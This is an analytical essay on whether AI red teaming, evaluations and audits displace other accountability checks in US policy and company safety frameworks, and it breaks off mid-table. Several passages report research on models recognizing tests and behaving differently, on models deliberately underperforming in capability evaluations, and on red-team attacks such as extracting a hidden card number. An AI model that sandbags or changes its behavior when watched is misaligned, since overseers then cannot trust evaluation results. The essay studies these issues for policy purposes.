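# How one favored safety technique displaces other accountability mechanisms in AI policy

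## The claim that testing crowds out other checks on AI

Governments can hold the developers and users of artificial intelligence accountable for their systems in several ways. They can require tests before release, send in outside examiners, make companies report accidents, or let injured people sue. Since 2023, policymakers in the United States, Britain and the European Union have favored testing. They began with red teaming, in which people look for a system's flaws by trying to make it fail or misbehave, as an adversary would. Structured evaluations of AI models followed, and then, in 2026, audits by outsiders. Some critics think this preference does damage beyond the weaknesses of the tests themselves, because a government that has settled on a test lets other checks lapse or never builds them. This effect, called crowding-out, is the loss or weakening of one accountability mechanism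 because policymakers adopted another.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, relied heavily on red teaming. The next day, Brian J. Chen, director of policy at the research institute Data & Society, told Axios that the rise of red teaming as a policy solution "has also had the effect of side-lining ..." (*What Biden's plan to rely on ethical hacking for AI safety leaves out*, 2023). He named two, algorithmic impact assessment and participatory governance, and called them critical for harms that come from how people and institutions use a system.

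The policy brief *AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms* (2023), by Friedler, Singh, Chen and colleagues, draws on interviews and on fieldwork at DEF CON, a large annual security conference. More than 2,200 people there attacked eight language models, working through 21 set challenges. More than a thousand submissions succeeded at one of these, extracting a hidden credit card number. The brief argues that red teaming works well on that kind of problem, where everyone can agree that a flaw is a flaw, but badly where people dispute what counts as failure, such as whether an output is fair. It also argues that red teaming should never serve as a seal of approval, since it covers only the tests that somebody ran. Because the organizers had fixed the challenges in advance, the exercise could not turn up kinds of failure that nobody had thought of. Some participants doubted that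 it was red teaming at all.

All of this supports the view that red teaming is insufficient by itself, but Chen makes the stronger claim that it crowds out other checks. Seat belts, for example, are insufficient without brakes, but they do not lead carmakers to leave out the brakes. The brief describes no government that gave up impact assessments because it had red teaming, and Chen did not name one to Axios. A later study from the same institute, *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025), comes a little closer to explaining how red teaming could displace other checks. Based on interviews with 26 people and observations of three public red-teaming events, it found that such events confine the public to judging systems that companies have already built, with no say over systems still in development. A government could cite such an event as public participation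 and feel no need to involve the public earlier, when it would matter more.

### What makes a mechanism one of accountability

The standard definition of accountability comes from Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), an article about European Union institutions. Bovens treats accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, with three stages. In the information stage, the actor must inform the forum about its conduct and justify it. In the debate stage, the forum can question the actor. In the last stage, the forum can pass judgment, and the actor may then face consequences. Scholars had disagreed about whether consequences belong in the definition. Bovens includes them because, he argues, the mere possibility of a sanction separates accountability from providing information without commitment. *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (2024) applies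 this scheme to AI. The actors are developers, manufacturers, deployers or users, the forum may be a court, a supervisor or an auditor, and a fine is one possible consequence.

Under Bovens's definition of accountability, a test only produces information that others can use to hold a company accountable. If engineers attack their own company's model and report to their manager, nobody outside the company can question the results. Publishing the results helps, but Bovens holds that transparency is not enough, since no particular forum has to examine what a company publishes. If the results go to a regulator who can demand an explanation and stop the release, all three of the definition's conditions are met.

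Bovens's definition also slightly weakens Chen's argument. Bovens treats public participation as input before a decision, separate from accountability, because it doesn't involve judgment afterward. So a government that drops a public consultation has lost something of value, but it has not lost accountability as Bovens defines it.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) applies Bovens's conditions to working arrangements and shows how much accountability depends on the judgment stage. Rost rates accountability as "strong" in the US Food and Drug Administration's regime for medical devices that use AI, and as "failing" in the voluntary commitments of leading AI companies. Both involve testing, but the agency also runs a database of adverse events and can recall a device, while no outside body can impose consequences on a company that breaks its voluntary promise. Rost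 stresses that these are one analyst's ratings, though this contrast would be hard to dispute.

### What each mechanism can show

Red teaming is best at finding failures that nobody anticipated. A good attacker needs only one success to prove that such a failure exists.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. Testers can repeat it on the next model, which lets them compare models in a way that free-form attacks do not. A capability evaluation tests for a dangerous ability, such as helping someone build a weapon, and can reveal that ability before anyone uses it.

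In an audit, someone other than the people who built the system examines it, or the company, against stated criteria and reports the findings in writing. Audits are especially useful for checking claims, such as whether the company ran the tests it says it ran and whether the safeguards it describes exist. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) similarly classifies audits and certification as checks on whether claims about a model hold, and capability tests and red teaming as measurements of what the model does. An audit's value depends on its criteria, and the study does not count audit requirements that don't state what the auditor must examine.

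An impact assessment is a written study of whom a system may harm and how, completed before the system goes into use. It starts from a particular setting, such as a welfare office that wants software to flag fraud, so it can include people who will never use the model and whom no test of the model would cover.

Those four checks can all come before any harm. Incident reporting is a duty or practice of telling an authority or the public when a system has caused or nearly caused harm. It provides a record of failures in real use, which no laboratory can. Liability is legal responsibility to pay for or answer for harm. Injured people can invoke it without waiting for a regulator to act, and a lawsuit can force the release of internal documents. Liability also attaches a financial cost to harms that nobody thought to test for. The drawback of both is that they usually start after something has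 gone wrong.

### Why policymakers like tests

Global policy proposals for the safety of advanced AI have "centred on" evaluations, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024), a British study based on interviews with 16 experts and a literature review. Evaluations are attractive because officials can easily call for them without first settling who owes what to whom, and because they yield a result. Technology companies already employ security teams that do similar work, and governments can arrange testing by agreement, without a new law.

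Among the alternatives to testing, liability rules have to pass a legislature and will meet organized opposition, and an impact assessment requires deciding which harms matter. A regulator costs money, and the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (2024) estimates that established safety regulators typically spend more than £100 million a year. The essay also describes how Britain and several other countries chose to set up safety institutes to study advanced AI rather than write binding rules for it, and how evaluating models then became the institutes' dominant approach.

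Ranjit Singh, who co-wrote the brief, told Axios that safety methods compete for scarce money and that red teaming has an advantage because it is well established and easy for companies to focus on. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) describes red teaming as convenient for both developers, who present it as proof of their public responsibility, and regulators, who rely on it to protect against harm.

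Tests are easy to specify but harder to carry out. The Ada Lovelace Institute's interviewees described serious evaluation as slow and expensive, with results sometimes out of date by the time they arrived. One auditing expert knew of a model that was not deployed because nobody could carry out a bias audit. People usually respond to a weak test by asking for a better one, which keeps attention on testing even when the aim is sensible. For example, *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, on the OECD's AI policy site, reports an emerging consensus that governments must promptly close the gap between what evaluations predict and how systems perform in the world.

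### Why a clean test is not safety

Suppose testers run a system 1,000 times and it never fails. If the trials are independent and each fails with probability p, the chance of n clean trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a clean run would still happen 5% of the time, so it solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the bound is very nearly 3/n. Doctors know this as the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons reporting zero complications from new keyhole operations.

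After 1,000 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3 in 1,000. At 10 million uses a day, that allows up to 30,000 failures a day.

The 30,000 failures a day are an upper limit at that level of confidence, and the true number may well be zero. But a system that fails once in 10,000 uses will pass the 1,000-trial test about nine times in ten, and will then fail about 1,000 times a day. To lower the upper limit to one failure a day, testers would need 30 million trials without a failure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) notes that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models handle billions a day.

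Testers can learn more from a small test than the number of failures. Jones and colleagues estimate, for each query, the probability that the model would give a harmful answer if asked repeatedly. Most of these probabilities are tiny, but the largest grow in a regular way as the number of queries rises, so testers can extrapolate to larger numbers of queries. When the researchers used 900 queries to predict the risk at 90,000, their forecasts of misuse came within a factor of ten of the true figure 86% of the time. This improves on the rule of three, but their forecasts spanned at most three orders of magnitude, and going from 1,000 trials to 10 million uses spans four.

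Both calculations assume that the trials resemble real use. A good deal can break that assumption:

- The format changes. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that measured safety can differ by about 5 to 20 percentage points between test formats. A model that answers multiple-choice questions safely may act otherwise inside a scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps.
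- The system changes. A company can alter a model after the test, or a customer can retrain it, and the Ada Lovelace Institute warns that even small changes can have unpredictable effects and may override safety features.
- The users change. People who want a harmful answer do not draw their questions at random from a test set. They keep trying, and they share what works.
- The model may recognize the test.

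The last problem, that models may recognize when they are being tested, is newer, and the evidence on it is unsettled. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that evaluations are the main evidence AI companies offer for a model's safety. A model that can tell it is being tested may behave differently than it would in use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue a judgment on a leading model's alignment because the model so often remarked that it was in a test. It is less clear how much recognizing a test changes a model's behavior. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews some experiments in which strengthening or weakening a model's awareness of the test changed its safety-relevant behavior, but the size and even the direction of the change varied between models. Another experiment it reviews, on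 openly available reasoning models, found that adding or deleting remarks about being tested in the models' written reasoning made little difference to their answers.

Red teamers look for the worst case, so an expert's failed attack is stronger evidence of safety than a random trial that finds no failure. But nobody can say how much stronger, so a clean red-team report doesn't provide a bound on the failure rate.

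*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that tests for dangerous capabilities can set a lower bound on a model's abilities but never an upper one. A model that completes a task certainly has the ability, but a failure may only mean that the testers prompted it badly. In the paper's example, GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, exploited 5% of a set of software vulnerabilities. Other researchers then gave the same model a better scaffold, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several. A regulator who had relied on the lower figure would have badly underestimated the model.

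Barnett and Thiergart make a partial exception for misuse by people. If testers are better than any likely attacker at drawing out a model's abilities, their failure to find a danger is some evidence that it isn't there. Barnett and Thiergart think testers could meet this condition in principle, but that current practice falls short. They make no such exception for forecasting what future models will do, or for a model that acts on its own and might deliberately underperform in a test. They conclude that evaluations should not be the main determinant of policy. They also admit that they have no adequate replacement, though critics sometimes speak as if one already existed.

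A test does the kind of harm Chen described when people treat it as a proxy for safety and assume that completing it shows more about safety than it measures. Audits can be misused in the same way. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls the field of AI auditing "developing but still immature."

### Four routes to crowding-out, and one the other way

The most direct way testing can crowd out other checks is by taking up political attention. A legislature takes up few AI measures in a session, and members who have voted for a testing requirement can tell constituents that they have dealt with the matter. Pressure for further measures then fades, an effect that experimenters have looked for in other policy fields. In AI policy, this form of crowding out is the hardest to document because there is no record of bills that were never written.

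Legal substitution is the most clearly documented kind because it appears in the text of a law. A legislature can grant a safe harbor, which protects a company from some legal claims if it has followed a stated practice such as testing. Congress can go further and use preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law, to replace a state's liability rules with a federal testing scheme.

Testing can also compete with other checks for staff and money. The people who could write an impact assessment are often the same people who run the red-team exercise, and an agency that spends its budget on a testing laboratory has less to spend on investigators. Singh's remark about scarce funds is relevant to this argument. The argument assumes a fixed budget, but a new testing program sometimes brings new money.

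The slowest way testing crowds out other checks is by narrowing what counts as a risk. Testers measure what they can, and officials may eventually come to equate AI risk with what the tests cover. The Ada Lovelace Institute found existing methods particularly poor at assessing effects on minority communities. Companies' safety frameworks, their published policies on which test results trigger which safeguards for their most capable models, show a similar slant. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) observes that they concentrate on a subset of risks and give less emphasis to unlawful surveillance and non-consensual intimate imagery. An official who thinks of risk this way will see little point in an impact assessment for a welfare office. But cause and effect could run the other way, since companies may have worried about weapons and cyberattacks first and built the tests to match.

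Adopting a test can also make other mechanisms easier to adopt or enforce, an effect called crowding-in. A written test result gives an auditor something to check and makes it harder for a company to argue in court that it could not have foreseen the harm. Barnett and Thiergart, despite their doubts, expect evaluations to serve as "coordination points", meaning shared evidence around which people can build support for stricter rules. The order of events offers some evidence of this. Several companies voluntarily published safety frameworks before the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and a California law, SB 53, both of which cover incident reporting as well as companies' own handling of risk. This sequence does not prove that the voluntary practice led to the later rules, but it is evidence against any simple rule that testing drives out everything else.

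### Three questions for any case

The same law can weaken one mechanism and strengthen another, so the general claim has to be assessed against particular decisions. Three questions distinguish crowding out from effects that resemble it.

1. Was another mechanism a live option?
2. Did decision-makers treat the favored technique as a reason to drop it?
3. Would it have failed anyway?

Testing can only have displaced a mechanism that was already in force or about to be adopted. A recommendation in a policy brief is not enough to show this. There should be a bill, a draft rule, a funded program or an existing duty. Much of what critics say testing has displaced never got that far.

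Showing that testing displaced another check requires evidence of policymakers' reasoning, such as a veto message, testimony, or the wording of a safe harbor. This evidence can mislead. A lobbyist who opposes liability will readily praise testing as the alternative, and a legislator may repeat the argument after deciding on other grounds. In that case, testing was used to justify the decision but did not cause it.

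The third is the hardest, because nobody can rerun the decision without the test. Industry opposition, cost or a change of government may have been enough to block the other mechanism. The best available check is usually to compare the case with a place or year in which the same proposal came up and no favored test was available. If the proposal also failed in that case, testing was probably not the cause.

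## Red teaming in US federal policy, 2022 to 2025

Chen was reacting to Executive Order 14110, so US federal policy is the first place to look for an accountability mechanism that red teaming displaced. A year before the order, the White House had published a white paper that relied on impact assessments, independent evaluation and public consultation. If red teaming displaced those, comparing the two documents should show the change.

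### The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published its *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* in October 2022, after a year of public meetings and requests for comment. The Blueprint sets out five principles for automated systems that affect people's rights, opportunities or access to services. It says these systems should be safe and effective, should not discriminate, should protect personal data and should come with notice and an explanation, and that people should be able to turn to a person instead. Most of its examples involve software that makes or shapes decisions about individuals. In one, hundreds of hospitals used a sepsis prediction model that performed worse than its designer claimed. In another, a hiring tool marked down résumés containing the word "women's."

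Testing was already important in the Blueprint, as one of several checks. The Blueprint called on developers to test a system before deployment, under conditions close to real use, and to compare it with the people or procedures it would replace. They were to be prepared to abandon the system if it did badly. The office also wanted developers to consult affected communities early, before introducing a system, and to give outside evaluators, including journalists and third-party auditors, access that a company could not revoke without good reason. For discrimination, it called for an algorithmic impact assessment that would report the results of the consultation, any disparities that remained after testing, and how the developer would correct them. The office wanted these assessments made public whenever possible.

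The Blueprint is non-binding and creates no right enforceable in court, according to a disclaimer at the front. In Bovens's terms, the office had described several forums that might question a developer but had given none of them a way to impose consequences.

### The companies' promises of July 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT the month after the Blueprint came out, and by mid-2023 the White House had turned to general-purpose models. That July, seven companies, among them Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, agreed to the eight promises in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The first was to have both their own staff and outsiders red-team their models. The companies also promised to:

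- share information about risks with each other and with governments;
- protect their model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, from theft;
- reward outsiders who report flaws;
- help users recognize AI-generated sound and images;
- publish reports on what their models can and cannot do;
- do research on risks to society, such as bias; and
- apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change.

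Fortune (2023) noted on the day of the announcement that some of the promises called for third-party oversight but did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

The approach to discrimination also changed. The Blueprint treated it as a subject for impact assessments of particular uses, while the commitments list it last among the risks for red teams to examine, after weapons, cyberattacks, tool use and self-replication. A red team can show that a model will give a biased answer, but not how a particular employer's use of the model affects job applicants. The companies also promised to report on fairness and study bias, so they did not rely on red teaming alone. Still, this is the closest the federal documents come to showing one technique replacing another.

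The White House presented the promises as a step toward law. It called them "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations" and wrote that new laws and enforcement would have to follow. The companies meant the promises to last until regulations on the same issues took effect. When eight more companies signed in September, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) described the administration as moving "urgently on regulatory action." Officials could have meant this and still have found that the pressure for a law eased once they had the promises, but we can't tell from their statements whether it did.

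The promises were also narrower than they sounded, since the July version covered only future models more powerful than any then available. That excluded GPT-4, the most capable model OpenAI was selling.

### Red teaming in public at DEF CON

The DEF CON exercise that Friedler and colleagues studied for their policy brief took place three weeks later. The White House had backed the event and announced it in May. The exercise covered eight models from companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

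Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024), in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, describe the crowd as a mix of security consultants, doctoral students, subject experts and some professional red teamers. Novices, including children, also took part because the organizers did not require programming skills. In their view, the event showed that organizers could bring together a wider range of people than most companies have on their own red teams.

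The findings were harder to use. The many successes at extracting a credit card number partly reflect what people could manage in a short session. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) found that crowds with limited time, at DEF CON and in an earlier exercise by Anthropic, mostly chose risks that were easy to attack. Risks that take longer to probe may not get tested. So a low number of successes in a category could mean either that the models were robust or that few people tried.

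### What Executive Order 14110 required

President Biden signed the order on October 30, 2023. The Federal Register text, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), defines AI red teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system." These flaws include "harmful or discriminatory outputs," unforeseen behavior and risks of misuse.

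The duty to report test results worked as follows:

1. The Secretary of Commerce had 90 days to impose it. The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a statute that gives the president powers over private industry for the sake of national defense.
2. It applied to companies that were developing a "dual-use foundation model," or showed that they intended to. This meant a large, broadly trained model that was good at tasks posing a serious risk to security, or that someone could easily modify to be. The order's examples were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, carrying out powerful cyberattacks and evading human control.
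3. Until the Secretary set more exact conditions, the amount of computation used in training decided which models counted. The threshold was 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences.
4. Companies had to tell the government, on an ongoing basis, about their training plans, who held the model weights and how they protected them. They also had to report the results of red-team tests and what they had done to meet safety objectives.
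5. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for technical standards, had 270 days to write guidelines for these tests. In the meantime, companies had to report any red teaming they had done on four subjects: biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication.

During that interim period, a company that had run no such tests had no results to report. The order set no passing score and did not tell the Secretary what to do about an alarming result, and its reporting section gave nobody the power to stop a release. This met only the first of Bovens's stages of accountability, where the actor informs the forum. It still went further than the voluntary commitments, since the government would now get the results whether or not a company wanted to share them.

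The interim list also leaves out discrimination, which the order's definition of red teaming includes, so the order at first required results only on threats to security. This fits the concern that testing narrows what officials count as a risk. A simpler explanation is that the requirement rested on the Defense Production Act, which is about national defense and would have been an odd basis for requiring reports on biased hiring software.

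### Counting the words

The table shows how often five terms occur in the three documents, counting related forms such as "auditor." The Blueprint counts cover the first 39 of its 73 pages, which contain all five principles and most of the detailed guidance on the first three.

| Term | Blueprint (first 39 pages) | July 2023 commitments | Executive Order 14110 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red team, red teaming | 0 | 8 | 9 |
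| Audit | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| Impact assessment | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Incident | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Liability | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This seems to support Chen. Red teaming goes from no mentions to being the most frequent term on the list, while impact assessment nearly disappears. Its two mentions in the order both refer to privacy impact assessments, an older requirement for federal agencies that handle personal data.

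Some of the pattern is weaker than it looks. The commitments are three pages long and the order is 36, so red teaming takes up a far smaller share of the order. Liability is absent from all three columns, including the one from before red teaming became popular, so red teaming can't have displaced it from these documents. Presidents don't create liability by executive order anyway, because that is mostly the job of legislatures and courts. One of the order's four uses of "incident" refers to a real incident-reporting program, in which the health department was to set up a central record of cases where AI had harmed patients.

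The larger problem with counting words is that the order often requires a thing without using its name.

### The order's other provisions

*Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, the order's entry in the AGORA database of AI laws and policies, classifies it as applying mainly to the government rather than the private sector. Most of the order consists of instructions to federal agencies, and many of those have nothing to do with testing models.

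Under the section on civil rights, the Attorney General had to coordinate enforcement of existing laws against discrimination involving AI. The health department had to plan for how states use algorithms in public benefits, including appeals to human reviewers and regular checks for unjust denials. The Secretary of Agriculture was to issue guidance that would let officials audit the logic behind individual benefit decisions. The housing department had to explain how tenant-screening software could violate fair housing law. These provisions relied on courts, regulators and appeals, which can impose consequences, while the reporting duty had no comparable mechanism.

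The order also required the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees how agencies operate, to write rules for the government's own use of AI. For uses that affect people's rights or safety, the rules were to make certain practices mandatory where appropriate. These included public consultation, assessing and mitigating disparate impacts, notice, continued monitoring and human review of adverse decisions. The order names the Blueprint as one of the two sources of these practices. Red teaming appears only among the subjects on which the budget office was to make recommendations. For government use, then, the Blueprint's mechanisms were to be compulsory while red teaming was optional, the opposite of what would follow from Chen's claim.

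The budget office issued the rules in March 2024 as memorandum M-24-10. Agencies had to complete an impact assessment for each AI use that affected rights or safety, covering its purpose, expected benefits, risks and data quality. They also had to test the system in realistic conditions and have it independently evaluated. An agency that had not done this by December 1, 2024 was supposed to stop using the system, although the memorandum allowed waivers and extensions. The memorandum was the first to turn the Blueprint's ideas into a general duty for federal agencies. In fairness to Chen, he spoke to Axios five months before it came out.

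If red teaming displaced other accountability mechanisms, it did so in the private sector. Companies building large models had to send the government their red-team results, but companies selling software for hiring or lending had no new federal duty to assess its impact. Existing discrimination law still applied to these sellers, and the order encouraged regulators to use their powers.

### What became of the order

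President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule in September 2024 to put the order's reporting requirement on a regular schedule, but had not finalized it. The revocation ended the reporting requirement and the order's instructions on civil rights, though civil rights laws remained in force.

A second order, published in the Federal Register (2025) on January 31, directed officials to review agency actions under Biden's order and the budget office to revise M-24-10. The replacement, memorandum M-25-21, came in April 2025 and kept the impact assessment and testing before deployment for "high-impact" AI, but dropped the separate duty to mitigate algorithmic discrimination.

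The impact assessment therefore lasted longer than the red-team reporting duty that had supposedly sidelined it, although in a weaker form and only for federal agencies. Testing of the most capable models also soon returned to presidential policy. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House called on the government to evaluate these models for national security risks, and Executive Order 14409 followed in 2026.

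### What companies meant by red teaming

Feffer and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University, noted that the order's definition did not settle which risks a red team should look for, who should take part, or how to report and handle the findings. To see how companies had filled these gaps, they compared six exercises: Microsoft's on Bing Chat, OpenAI's on GPT-4, DeepMind's on its model Gopher, Anthropic's two on versions of Claude, and the DEF CON event. They also surveyed the research literature and read the comments that companies and others sent to NIST about the order.

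The six exercises had little in common beyond the name:

- **Goals.** Some teams had a specific target, such as risks to national security. More often they were looking for "harmful" behavior in general.
- **People.** Some teams consisted of chosen experts and others of crowd workers or volunteers. In some cases language models did the attacking.
- **Resources.** Crowds had limited time and could reach the model only through its interface. Experts usually had more time, and sometimes a version of the model without its safeguards.
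- **Disclosure.** Only three of the six published examples of the harmful behavior they had found. One of those three released its full set of 38,961 attacks, while some of the others held back details as too sensitive.

A team of security experts and a team of crowd workers will find different flaws in the same model, so a company's statement that it has red-teamed its model means little unless readers know who did the testing and how.

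Feffer and colleagues concluded that treating red teaming as an answer to every risk comes close to "security theater," a term for measures that make people feel safer without making them much safer. They also argued that public discussion of red teaming does more to reassure regulators than to solve the problem. Their evidence supports the first point better than the second, because comparing red-team exercises can't show whether regulators were reassured and did less as a result. They also relied on what companies had disclosed, and they acknowledged that companies may do more in private. They do not dismiss the technique, and they end with a list of questions for organizers to settle before, during and after an exercise, including what would count as success and who would be responsible for fixing the flaws.

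Gillespie and colleagues, who work at Microsoft Research, are more concerned with the people involved. Someone has to decide what counts as a harmful answer before a red team can look for harmful answers, and in most companies an employee makes that decision. They compare this with the early years of social media, when platforms relied on their own engineers to judge harmful posts and underestimated the harms to women and to racial and sexual minorities. OpenAI did bring in more than 50 outside experts to test GPT-4, but most came from cybersecurity or from trust and safety, the field that polices abuse on online platforms.

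They also ask who does the work and on what terms. Employees have secure jobs but may be unable to refuse an assignment or speak publicly about what they find. Companies increasingly send the work to outside contractors, often overseas, where labor protections are harder to enforce. In an early project, Anthropic paid several hundred untrained crowd workers to provoke its chatbot into harmful answers and then rate how harmful they were. Content moderators have suffered psychologically from similar work. The essay draws on the researchers' earlier studies rather than new data, so it raises these problems but does less to show how common they are.

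The point about values matters most for accountability. The kind of impact assessment the Blueprint described would have asked affected communities what worried them. When a company's own staff choose what to test, those communities have no say unless the company invites them.

### Whether companies kept their promises

If red teaming had crowded out other practices inside companies, we would expect those companies to do red teaming well and neglect the rest. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on this. By then, 16 companies had signed the commitments, with Apple the last to sign in July 2024.

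The researchers broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each in the commitments' own words. A company scored a point only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on about 76%, and the whole group discussed the rest.

| Commitment | Average score |
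|---|---|
| Watermarking and provenance | 92% |
| Public reporting | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 55% |
| Information sharing | 53% |
| Red teaming | 35% |
| Society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Third-party reporting of flaws | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 17% or 23% |

The last row has two figures because the study gives Palantir a zero in one place and full marks in another. The top score is inflated because companies that make no audio or images got the watermarking points automatically. The eight companies that do make them averaged 84%.

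Red teaming, the first of the eight commitments, tied for fifth in company scores. Six companies scored zero on it. Seven companies documented internal red teaming and eight documented external red teaming, but only Anthropic and OpenAI showed that they had covered all the risks named in the commitment.

These figures measure disclosure, and a company may well have red-teamed its models without publishing anything about it. Wang and colleagues note that, apart from public reporting, the companies never promised to publish their evidence. The indicators also vary in difficulty, so small differences between commitments mean little. Even so, the scores do not suggest that red teaming thrived at the expense of everything else.

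The differences between companies support the same conclusion. The six companies that scored zero for red teaming averaged 17% on third-party reporting, while the other ten averaged 45%. Companies that documented one practice tended to document the other. This may only reflect size, because the six highest scorers overall were all members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of large developers. Still, the pattern is hard to reconcile with the idea that the two practices compete for a fixed budget.

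Wang and colleagues blame the design of the commitments for much of the companies' poor performance. The White House had created no way to monitor whether companies kept them, and much of the wording was too vague to check. Companies could also decide for themselves what counted as meeting a commitment. Meta, for example, claimed to have met the one on sharing information by citing material it had released publicly anyway.

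### Was anything displaced?

Red teaming could have displaced another mechanism only if that mechanism was a realistic option. Impact assessment was one for federal agencies, since the government adopted it five months after the executive order. For private companies, two bills in Congress would have required it. The American Data Privacy and Protection Act, which would have made large holders of personal data assess the impact of their algorithms, cleared a House committee by 53 votes to 2 in July 2022. It expired with that Congress in January 2023, before the companies made their voluntary commitments. The Algorithmic Accountability Act would have made large companies assess the impact of their automated decisions. Its sponsors reintroduced it in September 2023, between the voluntary commitments and the order. The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights doesn't qualify because it was only a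 recommendation.

There is also very little evidence that officials treated red teaming as a reason to drop other measures. The commitments called for binding laws, and the order carried the Blueprint's practices into rules for agencies. When President Trump revoked the order, he revoked its red-teaming duty too, so he was not acting on the view that red teaming had made the rest unnecessary. A more ordinary explanation for the shift in vocabulary after 2022 is the arrival of ChatGPT. Officials were now dealing with general-purpose models, which have no single use to assess, and the companies making them already used red teaming. The promises and the order may have made the debate in Congress less urgent, but no one has identified a vote or statement that was decided by this.

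The Algorithmic Accountability Act, which would have required companies to conduct impact assessments, failed again after 2023, but red teaming is not needed to explain why. Its sponsors had introduced it in 2019 and 2022, before red teaming had any place in federal AI policy, and it did not reach a floor vote in either Congress. The privacy bill never reached the House floor either, despite its lopsided committee vote.

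## Capability tests in AI companies' safety frameworks

Congress passed neither of those bills, so for several years the most detailed American rules on frontier models were the safety frameworks developers wrote for themselves. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December with its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind in May 2024 with its Frontier Safety Framework. Capability tests are central to all three, so these frameworks are a good place to look for other checks that testing has pushed aside.

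### How a framework works

A framework starts from a named danger and ends with a set of safeguards. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, the steps for chemical and biological weapons are roughly these:

1. Anthropic names the danger. Here, people with basic technical training use a model to make a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage.
2. It sets a capability threshold. A model crosses this one if it can "significantly help" people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make or obtain such a weapon and use it.
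3. Staff test the model for signs of that ability.
4. If they cannot make a good case that the model falls short of the threshold, the company applies safeguards. These include filters that block dangerous requests, controls on who gets unfiltered access, rewards for people who find ways around the filters, and protection of the model weights against theft.

Anthropic first applied this set of safeguards, which it calls ASL-3, in May 2025 because it could no longer rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, had the dangerous ability.

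A test that leads to a safeguard does more than the red-team reports under Executive Order 14110, which had no set consequence. But the company writes every step and judges the result, so the actor and the forum, in Bovens's terms, are nearly the same people. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. They then share it with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that has no financial stake in the company and chooses some of its directors.

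OpenAI's framework, revised in April 2025, has two thresholds for each danger. A model that reaches "High" needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development too. Google DeepMind sets "critical capability levels" and runs early-warning tests meant to catch a model before it reaches them. The companies disagree on which dangers to test for. OpenAI removed persuasion from its list in April 2025 and left it to other policies, and five months later Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own list.

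Governments helped spread these frameworks. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments had arranged. The companies promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in February 2025, and to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below that level. Finally, they promised to explain how, "if at all," outsiders such as governments and academics took part in the process, so a company could keep this promise by saying that no outsiders did.

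### What the revisions added and removed

Anthropic keeps a public log of its revisions, which makes its framework the easiest to follow over time. The first version called for tests specified in advance and repeated every three months, with a sixfold safety margin to allow for models growing more capable between tests. After a year, the company reviewed its compliance. One round of tests had finished three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities (Anthropic, 2026). In one domain, staff had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold margin.

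Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. In October 2024 it extended the interval to six months, dropped the fixed margin, and replaced the prespecified tests with a general argument that a model was far enough from the threshold. Some of this was sensible, since the company had found that rushing made the tests worse. But it had relaxed requirements it had failed to meet, and no outside body was in a position to object.

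The other commitments moved in both directions:

| Commitment | Earlier version | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping | No training or deployment of models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards (2025) | Delay in two situations that depend on competitors |
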